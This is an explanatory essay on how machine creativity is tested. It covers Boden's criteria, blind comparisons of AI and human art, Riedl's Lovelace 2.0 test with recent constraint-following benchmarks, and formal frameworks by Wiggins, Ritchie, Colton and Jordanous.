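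Their other main complaint is that imitation is the wrong standard for originality. People can often tell a child's painting from an adult's, and they could certainly tell a lawn that a bowerbird has decorated with Snickers wrappers from one that a gardener has laid out. It would be absurd to call the child or the bird less creative for that reason, and they think it equally wrong to penalise a machine for having a recognisable style. A test of imitation also rewards pastiche and cosmetic tricks. A Photoshop filter can make a holiday snap look remarkably Impressionist without innovating at all, and AARON uses random numbers to make its lines wobble like hand-drawn ones. Hofstadter suspected that this wobble was a large part of why people credited the program with artistic insight.

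The second criterion answers the point about the bowerbird, because a machine with an unmistakable style can still pass if people value its work. Experiments by Marcus Pearce and Geraint Wiggins, which Pease and Colton describe, partly answer the point about pastiche. Listeners tried to tell machine compositions from human ones, and they identified pieces that were too predictable as well as pieces that were too strange, so a piece needed some novelty to pass as human. The psychologist Alan Garnham observed that most great symphonies are by composers who did not invent the form. Still, a listener who judges a piece to be machine-made because it is too strange would probably have judged the work of a composer who was changing the rules the same way, so the first criterion can reward exploratory creativity but works against transformational creativity.

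Boden needs the "or" so that original machine art can pass without looking human, but the "or" also lets Starfish pass. Replacing it with "and" would exclude Starfish, along with any machine whose style people had learned to recognise. She seems to need a further condition about who made the artistic choices, and nobody can discover that by looking at the artefact.

Pease and Colton argue that judges need such information anyway. They cite a poetry reviewer, Askew, who decided that a poem about childbirth would be mediocre if a mother had written it but insightful if a man had. If that is a reasonable way to read, a test that hides the author withholds information the judge needs. Their proposed FACE and IDEA models take into account a program's process and its effect on audiences.

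### From the Dartmouth contests to AI poetry

Since Boden's paper, researchers have run many of the blind comparisons that she lacked. Machines did poorly in the early ones. In 2016, Dartmouth College's Neukom Institute held contests for programs that composed dance music or wrote stories or sonnets, and received only thirteen entries in all. Undark's *Can a Computer Be Creative?* reports that 39 percent of the audience took the winning music entry for human work. One of the three story judges was fooled once, and no sonnet judge was fooled. The institute's director, Dan Rockmore, had thought sonnets suited machines because "the sonnet is an algorithm" that people have been executing for centuries.

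Eight years later, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, which reported the opposite result for poetry. In their experiment, readers judged a language model's poems to be human-written more often than they did poems by famous poets. Taken together, the readers' judgments satisfied both of Boden's criteria. Porter and Machery suspected that readers were treating their own enjoyment as a sign of a human author, and later work on pictures supports this.

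### Pictures

Gajewska tested both criteria on pictures. She recruited 46 Polish master's students in cognitive science or computer science and used mostly images from DALL-E 2. In one task, the students saw five pairs of pictures and had to pick the machine's picture from each. They were right 75.2 percent of the time. In another task, they judged three pictures one at a time and were right 46.4 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. They also rated how much they liked four other pictures, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two AI images averaged 3.3 and the two human ones 3.2.

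These averages cover widely varying results for individual pictures. When Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* was paired with DALL-E 2's variation on it, 93.5 percent of the students answered correctly, perhaps because they knew the Klimt. In the single-picture task, 78 percent wrongly credited a human with an AI picture of a melancholy puppy drinking coffee in a diner, in the style of Edward Hopper. Without the puppy, the average share of correct answers for single pictures would rise from 46 to about 59 percent. The ratings come from two comparisons with opposite results. An AI picture of an opera scene scored 3.9 against 2.7 for a crowded seventeenth-century interior, while a human digital artist's work scored 3.4 against 3.0 for DALL-E 2's picture of a dinosaur party.

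The choice of images also favoured DALL-E 2. Gajewska took its pictures from OpenAI's social media posts, where a company naturally shows its best work, and then looked for human paintings that resembled them. She concludes that DALL-E 2 fooled its judges at least 30 percent of the time in both formats, but the figure for the pairs was only about 25 percent. Although her title names the Lovelace Test, she ran a small test of Boden's criteria and did not examine whether DALL-E 2's designers could explain its pictures.

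In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten ran a much larger test. It showed readers 24 well-regarded pictures by humans, some from the fifteenth century, and 26 AI-generated pictures submitted by people who make AI art. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), who analysed the responses in *Beauty Is Human*, 11,123 people took part and the median participant identified 60 percent of the pictures correctly. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-generated. Even among those most negative about AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-generated favourite.

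Image models have improved since these pictures were made. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reviews a study in which detection rates fell substantially for images from more advanced models, so DALL-E 2's results probably understate what its successors can do.

### Prose

The best evidence about prose comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Language models and 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers then compared one another's passages with the models', and 516 college-educated general readers also compared human and machine passages. Neither group knew which were which.

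In the first round, the models received the same instructions as the writers, with twenty sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the passage should contain. The experts strongly preferred the human passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which appears to report on the same contest, says they did so in 82.7 percent of cases. But general readers already thought the models' passages were better written.

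For the second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. The experts now preferred the machine's writing in 62 percent of cases. When judging fidelity to the author's style, they had about a 74 percent chance of choosing the machine's writing, and general readers had about an 80 percent chance. Software for detecting AI text had caught 97 percent of the first-round passages but only 3 percent of these. The researchers also checked that the models had not copied sentences from the books.

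The result is impressive, and the models tested are now old. But they didn't have to invent a style or decide what to write about, because the style came from the authors they imitated and a summary described what happens in the passage. The human writers worked from the same kind of summary, which makes the contest fair. The contest measures how well a writer can carry out a given idea in someone else's style, which is a real literary skill but only part of what a novelist does.

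Machine authorship may still be detectable in longer stories. *StoryScope* (2026) compares human and AI stories of roughly 5,000 words and finds that their narrative choices differ even after the analysis removes surface style. The human stories were also more unusual, with an average rarity at the 71st percentile, compared with the 49th for the AI stories. Readers of a 450-word excerpt would have little chance to notice such differences. In a New York Times quiz that used short passages, 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI versions.

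### Music

Emmy's modern successors generate finished recordings, including the singing. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired songs by independent artists with songs from Suno, a commercial music generator, that users had shared on Reddit. It analysed answers from 308 listeners. Those who named one song in a pair as the machine's were right 53 percent of the time, about chance, when the two songs had nothing particular in common, and 66 percent of the time when the songs were very similar. Gajewska's students also did better with matched pictures than with one picture alone, so comparing similar works seems to make the test harder for the machine to pass.

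Those percentages leave out the 43 percent of answers in which listeners said both songs were AI, neither was, or they could not tell. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, so these answers were wrong. With them included, listeners correctly identified the AI song in about a third of answers.

*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) reports a small test closer to Emmy's task. Twenty trained musicians heard a piece by Beethoven and a machine's imitation. Nine took the Beethoven for the human work, nine took the imitation, and two were unsure. The paper treats the even split as strong evidence that experts cannot tell the difference. But with only eighteen votes, the result is compatible with experts being right anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 percent of the time.

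### What happens when people know

All of these comparisons hid who made the work. When researchers tell people that a machine made a painting, people like it less and rate it as less beautiful, profound and valuable. Chen and colleagues review many experiments in which the work stays the same and only the label changes. The machine label lowers ratings even when participants say they cannot tell human and machine works apart, and even when they learn where an image came from after rating it blind. The effect also appears with music. It can be small, as it was in one experiment on paintings that Gajewska describes.

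Judging a picture less beautiful after learning that a machine made it looks like prejudice, since the canvas has not changed. It is less clear that judging it less creative is prejudice, because someone who learns that a striking image is a copy has good reason to think less of the copyist's imagination. Learning that a machine produced the image might reasonably raise similar questions about how it was made.

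This bias led many people to dismiss Emmy's music because a computer had composed it, and some refused to listen at all. Others enjoyed the scores but regarded them as computer output, which a machine could reproduce forever. In 2005, Cope destroyed the database he had spent 25 years building, so that Emmy would have a finite body of work, as a dead composer does. In *Authenticity and Computer Art*, Boden describes the attitude he was fighting as a refusal to accept computer art under any circumstances, on the grounds that it must lack authenticity.

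Whether a machine passes the test for aesthetic value can therefore depend on whether the judges know that a machine made the work. The contest with the fine-tuned models was entirely blind, and Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether readers would still prefer the machine's passages if they knew their source.

Hiding the author does not remove the effect completely, because people guess who made the work. In the Astral Codex Ten data, participants judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while other participants judged those same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures, whether a person or a machine had made them. People may enjoy a picture more when they believe that a person made it, or they may reason, as Porter and Machery proposed, that something so good must be human work. Chen and colleagues could not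 fully separate the two explanations. In the poetry data, where readers rated each poem before guessing its author, each extra point on a seven-point scale went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance that they would call it human.

This is a problem for Boden's test because her two criteria are supposed to be different. If people judge a work to be human-made partly because they like it, a machine that makes attractive pictures will also do better on indistinguishability, without working any more like a human. Meeting both criteria is then less impressive than it would be if they were independent.

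### Who earns the pass

How much a pass reveals about the machine depends on what the machine had to do. Starfish had to react to noise and movement, which simple devices such as burglar alarms can also do. A fine-tuned language model had to write several hundred words of new, coherent prose that experts preferred to the work of trained writers, and nobody knows of a simple trick for doing that. This can reasonably count as evidence of considerable linguistic ability, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could decide what is worth writing about, since a person had already decided that.

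The result depends just as much on who judges. General readers would have passed the models on the writing quality of the first-round passages, while the experts would have failed them. General readers also barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.12 on the quality of the second-round passages, compared with 0.67 for the experts. But even some of the experts began to doubt their own sense of good writing, and in interviews afterwards they described something like an identity crisis on learning that they had preferred the machine's work. Turing recognized the general problem in 1948, when he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as well as on the thing itself (quoted in Bishop, 2010, *The Imitation Game*).

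The results also depend on who chose the outputs. OpenAI picked the pictures it posted, and Suno's users picked the songs they shared. Suppose that only one in fifty of a program's pictures is good enough to pass. Someone who generates 200 has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one good picture, and an audience that sees only the best one will badly overestimate the program. The person who picked it has also supplied the judgement of value, which is one of Boden's three conditions for creativity.

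A 2021 experiment by Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink tested the effect of human selection on poems by GPT-2, an early language model. Readers could not reliably tell the poems from human ones when people had picked out the best, but they could when the researchers drew the poems at random. The same model wrote the poems in both cases, so human selection determined whether it passed.

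## Lovelace 2.0: making something to order

In the Lovelace 2.0 Test, the judge orders a work and then inspects the result, so nobody can pick out the program's best work beforehand. Riedl wanted to keep testing machines through what they create, but he thought nothing could ever pass the 2001 test. He also set aside Boden's three criteria because he saw no clear way to measure them. His judge has the easier task of deciding whether the machine made what the judge asked for.

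### The rules

Each test involves an artificial agent and two people, an evaluator and a referee.

1. The evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story, a poem or a picture, and a set of constraints. A constraint can be any requirement that someone can express in ordinary language.
2. The referee, an expert on that type of artefact, vetoes the request if it would be unrealistic to expect an average person to meet it.
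3. The agent makes the artefact.
4. The evaluator decides whether the result is a valid example of the type and meets every constraint.

Riedl's example is a request for a story in which a boy loves a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with help from a talking cat. The quality of the writing would not affect the result. A story would pass if it had all of these elements and fail if, for example, the boy defeated the aliens himself.

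Beauty does not count because Riedl did not want to confuse intelligence with skill. He told New Scientist that the average person can play Pictionary, a game of drawing things for others to guess, but "can't produce a Picasso". Ignoring beauty also partly avoids a problem with Boden's version, in which people thought less of a work once they learned that a machine had made it. Riedl's evaluator knows from the start that the artist is a machine. A prejudiced evaluator may find the machine's picture ugly, but can hardly deny that it shows a man holding a penguin, if that was the request.

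The constraints also stop the agent from handing over something ready-made. Riedl calls the test "Google-proof" because a search is unlikely to turn up a story that fits. Even if evaluators had only 1,000 demands to choose from, they could combine eight of them in about 24 billion billion ways, too many to store an answer to each. Riedl adds that the constraints make the test resistant to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. That claim is too strong, because the number of combinations only rules out a rulebook that lists finished answers. Searle's rulebook can contain any procedure that a computer can run, including one for writing stories.

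### From stories to intelligence

To support his claim that writing fiction requires intelligence, Riedl cites AI researcher Patrick Winston's hypothesis that telling and understanding stories is central to human intelligence. He also lists the abilities a storyteller needs, and the talking cat example shows why each might matter.

The writer needs commonsense knowledge, for instance that a girl cannot walk to a spaceship and that people search for someone who vanishes. The writer also has to plan, because each event must make the next one possible. The cat, for example, must learn something useful before the girl needs it. The writer has to keep track of what each character knows, too. The girl does not know at first what has happened to the boy, even if the reader does, and she must act on what she believes. Her feelings have to be strong enough to explain the risks she takes. Finally,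 the writer must decide what to tell the reader and when.

A short enough story can skip most of this. "Aliens took the boy who loved Ann, so her talking cat told her their weakness and she saved the world" arguably meets the request in one sentence. A dissatisfied evaluator can choose a next constraint that tests the ability that seems to be missing. For example, the evaluator might require a story in which the aliens act throughout on a false belief about the cat, and the reader learns the truth before they do. A story that meets this constraint is much better evidence that the system understands other minds.

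Riedl wrote that no story generator of 2014 could pass, because most needed somebody to describe the world of the story in advance, as BRUTUS's designers had described Professor Hart and his committee. Newer programs could gather such knowledge when they needed it, but they could not understand complex constraints. Language models have largely removed both obstacles. If a model reliably passed demanding rounds, anyone who accepts Riedl's premise would have to grant it these abilities at an amateur's level, and a skeptic would have to explain how it writes coherent stories without them.

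### The score

To compare agents, each evaluator runs a series of tests. The first request has one constraint, the second has two, and so on until the agent fails. The agent's score is the number of the first round it fails, averaged over all the evaluators. For example, an agent that first fails at round 4 with one evaluator, round 6 with another and round 8 with a third scores (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6.

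Riedl describes this figure as the mean number of challenges passed, but the agent passed 3, 5 and 7 rounds, an average of 5. The figure is higher because the formula also counts the failed round. In MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting the Rules of Turing's Imitation Game* (2015), Riedl again said that the score is based on the number of rounds passed, and a survey, *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), repeats both the formula and the mismatched description. The extra round always adds one to the score, so it does not affect how agents rank. But an agent that fails immediately scores 1 instead of 0, and two laboratories that read the rule differently would publish scores that are not comparable.

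The formula also gives no score to an agent that never fails. Riedl said in the New Scientist interview that the judge could stop once satisfied that the machine had shown enough intelligence, in which case there is no failed round to count.

A small difference in reliability can produce a large difference in score. To pass the first five rounds, an agent has to meet 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 constraints without failing any. If it makes a new artefact each time and its failures are independent, an agent that meets any single constraint 85 percent of the time will pass 2.2 rounds on average. At 95 percent it will pass 4.6, and at 99 percent it will pass 11.5.

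Constraints also differ in difficulty, and Riedl wrote that measuring this difficulty might need further work. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o included a title every time the instructions called for one, but produced the required number of sentences only 73 percent of the time. An evaluator who starts with sentence counts will finish sooner than one who starts with titles. Riedl suggested recording a judge's requests and giving them to many AIs, which would make the comparison fairer, but reused requests could end up in the AIs' training data.

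The test has no pass mark. Riedl told MIT Technology Review that it is "ultimately futile" to draw a definite boundary for intelligence, and asked whether we would ever do so for humans. Gajewska still reads a standard into the test, and would count it as compelling evidence of intelligence if a machine met the constraints at least as well as an average person. Applying that standard would require giving people the same requests, since a score of 6 would be impressive if most people scored 4 but much less so if they scored 20.

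### Attempts to run the test

Nobody appears to have published a run of the test as Riedl described it, with several evaluators, a referee and one more constraint each round. The labor required may be part of the reason, since the 2021 survey lists the need for "massive human intervention" as the test's drawback.

Noever and Ciolino came closest in *The Turing Deception* (2022). They gave ChatGPT Riedl's request for the story with the aliens and the cat, and printed the result as a direct answer to his challenge. They used no referee, ran no further rounds and gave no score. The request had also been public for eight years, so it was a poor choice for a test that is supposed to be Google-proof.

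In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, its first widely known image generator and a system of the kind Riedl had imagined. It drew an armchair in the shape of an avocado very well, though according to Neatorama's *The Future Of AI Lies In An Avocado Armchair* (2021) it did less well with "a snail made of harp". Riedl had no direct access to the model. Judging from OpenAI's demonstration, he said that it "understands how to put a tutu on a vegetable", KTVZ reported. He inferred understanding from a picture that met an odd request, much as an evaluator in his test would. But he had never treated creativity as the whole of intelligence. In 2015 he listed it alongside conversation, problem-solving and knowledge.

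### How many constraints can models meet?

Other tests give some idea of how current models would do. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to twelve constraints each. As in Riedl's test, missing one constraint meant failing the task. A model might have to write an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, using the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" but no letter "e" and no word longer than eight letters. A program checked the answers.

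The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded less than half the time once there were seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Failing one constraint hardly affected a model's chance of failing another, so its chance of meeting them all was roughly the product of its chances of meeting each one, as in the calculation above. Asking the models to plan first made no difference. Letting them correct their answers or take the best of five attempts let them handle only one or two more constraints.

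These results probably understate what the models could do in Riedl's test. Few people could write three paragraphs under the rules for that essay, so a referee might well veto the task. Constraints can also conflict. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions at once. It followed the one to answer in JSON, a data format, which made four of the others impossible to follow. A human referee would have to notice such conflicts. Vasileva screened them out, which at twelve constraints meant rejecting about 98 percent of the random combinations.

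When the constraints are easier, models can meet far more of them. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, and the best included 68 percent of them. A year later, the software company Arize repeated the experiment and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that new models included all 500, and that GPT-5.5 included about 99 percent of 5,000. The same model usually failed with seven of Vasileva's constraints. Under Riedl's rule, 99 percent is still a failure, because about fifty words are missing. A referee would surely have agreed with GPT-5.5 when it sometimes replied that it could not fit 4,000 exact terms into a coherent report.

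Riedl's evaluator keeps making new demands, and models handle this less well than a single long list. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, simulated users who added, changed and withdrew requirements over a long conversation, which ended only after three failures in a row. GPT-5's longest run of perfect answers averaged 8.8 turns and Gemini 3.0 Pro's averaged 7.2. Riedl's test would have stopped at the first failure, which could come well before the longest run.

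None of these tasks required a story. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) used 160 requests that are much more like Riedl's. One is for a second-person story about a maintenance worker on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. The story must reveal that she is an android with a broken memory chip, contain the phrase "cold silicon dawn", and end as she opens a hidden room full of sleeping children.

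Six fairly small models with downloadable weights scored 85 percent on the requirements, with half marks for partial success, when they received the whole request at once. They scored 74 percent when the requirements arrived one at a time and they had to keep revising the story. The revised stories were also less coherent, even when they met just as many requirements. Riedl does not specify whether each round starts a new story or adds a requirement to the old one, but the choice would evidently affect the score. If these models meet a single requirement roughly 85 percent of the time, they would pass about two rounds on average. Larger models would presumably do better, but nobody seems to have measured by how much on requests like these.

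### Is following instructions creative?

Even if a model passed twenty rounds, a critic could still say that it had only followed instructions, because the evaluator thought of the aliens and the cat and the model filled in the rest. Noever and Ciolino come close to this view when they say that writing the prompt is the most creative part of getting good output from today's AI.

Riedl's reply depends on a sceptical evaluator, who can choose constraints they expect the machine to fail and, if it meets them, add more or harder ones. A machine that keeps meeting them should surprise even a determined doubter, so the test again includes surprise, one of Boden's criteria, as the evaluator's reaction.

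Making requests specific is a good answer to the suspicion that the machine is copying. *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a story-writing benchmark. A model asked for a story about a dragon may retell the best one in its training data, but a more specific request leaves fewer stories to retell. The benchmark therefore adds constraints and treats a smaller drop in quality as a sign of greater creativity. When the number of constraints rose from 7 to 39, the chance of meeting a constraint fell by about 35 percent for LLaMA-2 7B and about 20 percent for Gemma-7B, both small models.

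However, a model may fail with 39 constraints because it loses track of some of them, as a person with plenty of imagination might. Vasileva's models also did much worse as constraints were added, on tasks where most of the difficulty lay in counting and avoiding letters.

Adding constraints doesn't necessarily demand more creativity either, because each one settles something the writer would otherwise have to decide. After forty constraints, the evaluator may have worked out the whole plot, so the machine only has to write the sentences. Some constraints even make the work easier. Atmakuru and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to write fantasy, where anything can happen and almost any set of demands will fit together, so they restricted their benchmark to realistic fiction. Riedl's example, which asks for aliens and a talking cat, allows fantasy.

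There is also evidence that a story can meet its constraints without being very original. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the stories that scored 85 percent on the requirements averaged only about 2.4 out of 5 in automated ratings of originality. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) compared short stories that 60 models and 60 people wrote around given cue words. The models' stories were less novel, surprising and varied than those of average writers, although non-expert readers rated the models' stories more creative. Under Riedl's rules, any of those stories could pass if it used the cue words.

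Riedl could accept much of this, since he asks only for amateur work and counts understanding the request as part of what the test measures. He could also add that a constraint can demand creativity directly. An evaluator might ask for a riddle that nobody in the room can solve but whose answer everyone accepts once they hear it, or borrow Pease and Colton's request for a drawing that breaks the rules of Impressionism. The referee would have no reason to object to the riddle, because an average person could attempt it.

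Constraints like these answer the critic much better than more plot points would, but it is harder to judge whether an artefact meets them. When Georgia Tech announced the test in 2014, it said an advantage was that evaluators would not have to make value judgements, such as whether an artefact was surprising. But an evaluator who asks for a surprising riddle has to judge whether the result is surprising, and another evaluator may disagree.

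## Formal criteria built on Boden's theory

Riedl's test provides no way to resolve disagreements between evaluators about whether a machine's riddle is surprising. Researchers in computational creativity had begun working on this kind of problem more than a decade earlier, restating Boden's ideas as definitions and formulas that others could check.

### Wiggins's framework

Boden says that rules define a conceptual space, but she does not separate the rules by function. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) distinguishes three sets of rules: R determines what belongs to the space, T describes how a particular creator gets from one idea to the next, and E determines how valuable a result is. The space lies inside a universe of everything conceivable, including unfinished ideas.

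Separating R from T makes it possible to describe two people who work in the same style with very different success. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a hymn tune in the manner of Bach at first sight, with a student struggling to do it for the first time. The rules of the style are the same for both, but their techniques differ.

For example, suppose the universe is all 3,125 five-note melodies drawn from do, re, mi, fa and sol. Under R, a melody must begin and end on do, and each note after the first must repeat the previous one or be next to it on the scale. Only nine melodies satisfy both rules. Under E, a melody is valuable if it has at least three different notes, and of the nine, only do re mi re do does.

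A composer's technique T might be to start from do do do do do and keep raising the middle note. The first result, do do re do do, is in the space but has no value. The second, do do mi do do, and all later results break the rule about neighbouring notes. Wiggins calls straying outside the space "aberration". He calls the composer's failure to find the one valuable melody, which R allows, "generative uninspiration". The usual remedy is to change T. If the composer can raise any of the three middle notes, four changes are enough to reach do re mi re do without breaking a rule.

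All of this is exploratory creativity, because R stays the same. Transformational creativity requires the composer to change R. If the second rule is changed to let a note be up to two places away from the previous one, the space grows from nine melodies to 32. Of these, 17 are valuable, including do mi sol mi do, a broken chord that the old rule excluded.

To find this change, the composer has to search through possible rules much as they would search through melodies. One candidate rule allows larger leaps, another lets a melody end on any note, and the composer checks whether each allows something new that scores well under E. Wiggins shows that the two searches have the same formal structure, with a language for writing rules taking the place of the universe of melodies. In this sense, transformational creativity is exploratory creativity applied to rules.

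This result weakens Boden's view that transformation is the more significant kind of creativity. Changing the rules might add only one dull melody, and a discovery inside the old space might be extremely hard to make. Wiggins still thinks the distinction matters, because a creator must be in some sense aware of the rules to search among them. He puts happy accidents, such as a composer hitting a wrong note and liking it, in a separate category.

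The distinction also depends on how the rules are written. If R had included from the start a rule that composers may choose their own largest leap, choosing two places would count as exploration, although the melodies would be the same. A test for transformation therefore needs rules that are fixed before the program runs.

Researchers have mostly used the framework, which doesn't give programs a score, to describe and compare creative systems. *A Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems* (Wiggins, 2019) applies it to the development of art music from the tenth to the twentieth century. Wiggins and Forth (2018) used it to compare ways of composing music by algorithm, and Kantosalo and Toivonen (2016) extended it to a person and a program taking turns working on the same piece. Outside the field, it has had some influence on a formal account of planning for agents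 that have to improvise.

### Ritchie's criteria

In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, Ritchie (2007) aims to assess creativity with scores. He ignores how a program works, since people usually judge human artists without knowing what went on in their heads. Instead, judges give each output two scores between 0 and 1. Typicality is how far the output is an example of the intended kind of thing, and quality is how good an example it is. A weak pun has high typicality as a joke but low quality, while a random string of words has low typicality.

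Ritchie also compares the outputs with the inspiring set, the examples that guided the program's construction. A program that only reproduces this set adds nothing to it. The comparison keeps the focus on P-creativity because it tests only whether an output differs from what went into the program.

He lists 18 criteria, two of which measure how often a program produces something new and good. Let N be the outputs that are not in the inspiring set, and let the vertical bars mean "the number of":

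- Conventional skill = |outputs in N with typicality ≥ α and quality ≥ γ| / |N|
- Unconventional skill = |outputs in N with typicality ≤ β and quality ≥ γ| / |N|

The evaluator chooses the thresholds α, β and γ. Suppose the inspiring set contains only do re mi re do, and judges give a program's six melodies these scores:

| Melody | Typicality | Quality | In the inspiring set? |
|---|---|---|---|
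| do re mi re do | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| do re re re do | 0.8 | 0.3 | No |
| do re do re do | 0.8 | 0.6 | No |
| do mi sol mi do | 0.4 | 0.9 | No |
| sol mi do re mi | 0.2 | 0.6 | No |
| do sol do sol do | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |

Five melodies are new. With all three thresholds at 0.5, one of the five is typical and good, so conventional skill is 1/5 = 0.2. Two are untypical and good, so unconventional skill is 2/5 = 0.4. If the evaluator raises the quality threshold to 0.7, conventional skill falls to 0 and unconventional skill to 0.2, although the melodies and the judges' opinions are the same.

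Ritchie suggests that good typical outputs might correspond to Boden's exploratory creativity and good untypical ones to transformational creativity. He cautions that Boden was describing processes, whereas his own criteria apply only to results. This matters because a program whose rules allowed large leaps from the start could produce do mi sol mi do without transforming those rules.

Other researchers soon applied the criteria to real programs, and Ritchie reviews the results. One of these programs was WASP, which writes Spanish verse and used a sixteenth-century sonnet as its inspiring set. Volunteers rated 168 of its stanzas, which averaged 0.71 for typicality and 0.47 for quality. Its designer, Pablo Gervás, tried five combinations of thresholds. The share of typical stanzas that counted as good ranged from 28 to 89 percent, so the same program could look poor or excellent depending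 on the thresholds.

The definition of quality mattered even more for Dupond, a program that paraphrases sentences. In one of its modes, half the results were good if quality meant keeping the original meaning, but only 5 percent if it meant being easier to understand. The team studying Divago, which invents concepts by blending known ones such as a horse and a bird, measured quality by how well a result met the goal the program was already pursuing, without human judges. In one of Divago's three domains, every result was good by this measure.

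The teams used the same formulas for different things, so their scores are not comparable. Ritchie objects that they treated his list of criteria as a checklist for giving a program a creativity profile. He meant evaluators to choose and defend the criteria that suited their purpose. He gives no figures for how closely the judges in these studies agreed.

The inspiring set also raised a difficulty in detecting fine-tuning, which here means stocking a program with knowledge chosen to produce particular results. Colton, Pease and Ritchie had proposed removing a piece of knowledge and looking at which good outputs disappear. If they include known works and no new ones, that knowledge was there to reproduce old successes. WASP scored zero for fine-tuning, but only because it never reproduced its sonnet exactly. A program that changed one word of a famous poem could also score zero. Ritchie suggests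 counting anything within a certain distance of the inspiring set as a copy, which requires an accepted measure of distance.

### Judging more than the output

Simon Colton thought people had good reasons for refusing to call software creative even when they liked its output. As Pease and Colton explain, he sorted the usual complaints into three groups: the software lacks skill, appreciation of what it is doing, or imagination. He concluded that designers should build software whose behaviour people might regard as skilful, appreciative and imaginative. A melody program could meet these criteria by writing correct melodies, recognising which are good, and trying something its usual method would not have produced.

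These demands help identify what a program lacks. A photo filter can have skill, for example, but it cannot distinguish good pictures from bad ones. Language models make appreciation harder to judge, because they can produce fluent commentary on any poem, including a bad one of their own. To test whether the commentary reflects any judgement, an evaluator could check whether the model's ratings of its own poems agree with those of independent readers. Ritchie had suggested this kind of check for programs that rate their own output.

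Pease and Colton's FACE model, part of their alternative to Turing-style tests, assesses software by what it contributed. FACE stands for framing information, aesthetic measures, concepts and expressions of concepts. In the melody example, a particular tune is an expression, the idea of a tune that rises and falls back is a concept, a preference for wide leaps is an aesthetic measure, and a programme note is framing. Software can produce any of these itself or, at a higher level, invent a method for producing them. A program that writes tunes to its designer's concept and taste performs only one kind of creative act, however good the tunes are. The model therefore helps in assessing Starfish, the exhibit that passed Boden's test although people had made all the artistic choices.

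Their IDEA model describes the effect of a creative act on an audience. Each member of an imagined ideal audience rates how much they like or dislike the act and how much mental effort they put into appreciating it. The model measures divisiveness separately from popularity, because a piece that half the audience loves and half hates may get the same average rating as one that leaves everyone indifferent. The ideal audience is assumed to know everything relevant about the background and how the software was developed. Real audiences don't, so an evaluator who uses one has to guess how much this lack of knowledge affects the ratings.

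*A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* (Jordanous, 2012) lets evaluators choose their own standards but requires them to state what those are. Evaluators first define creativity, both in general and in the program's field. They then derive specific standards from the definition, test the program against them and report the results. To help evaluators define creativity, Anna Jordanous analysed the vocabulary of academic papers on the subject and extracted fourteen components, including originality, value, independence and social communication. She tried the procedure on programs that improvise music.

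Under this procedure, the Divago team would have had to state that it defined quality as success at the program's own goal, and readers could have judged whether that definition mattered to them. Two evaluators can still follow every step and reach opposite verdicts because they started from different definitions, but they will know why they disagree. That was often unclear when evaluators each gave Ritchie's symbols their own meanings.

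In *Computing Machinery and Creativity* (2014), Daniel Berrar and Alfons Schuster objected to judging a program at a single moment. They thought Turing-style tests would lead research in unproductive directions, and proposed a procedure that follows how creativity unfolds over time. A program with one good idea may do as well in a single exhibition as one that keeps developing, but a year of observations would show the difference. Repeated observations would also allow better statistical tests than a single verdict does. The procedure is only an outline, however, and an evaluator would still need a way to score each stage.

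### Does a language model have a conceptual space?

Wiggins's framework works best for programs whose rules someone can write down. A large language model has billions of numerical parameters instead of a written list of rules, and each way of assigning it a conceptual space has drawbacks.

If the conceptual space is everything a language model could produce, it contains every possible text, because the model gives every string of words some probability, however small. Wiggins points out that if a conceptual space fills the whole universe, exploration can reach everything and transformation becomes unnecessary. If the space is only what the model is likely to produce, somebody has to choose a probability threshold, and a request for nonsense verse will change which texts pass it without changing the model. If the space is whatever resembles the training data, nobody can survey it. Ritchie's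 inspiring set has the same problem when it includes much of the internet.

Wiggins himself gives a better answer when he says that R should be external to any one creator and represent what a community agrees on, while T belongs to the individual. Kekulé changed the rules of chemistry when he proposed a ring of carbon atoms, and historians can say so without finding those rules in his head. A model could likewise change the rules of a field even if it has no written rules of its own. Wiggins also requires the creator to be aware of the rules, which is harder to establish for a model. Models can state the rules of a sonnet and suggest new ones, but he doesn't say whether that is enough.

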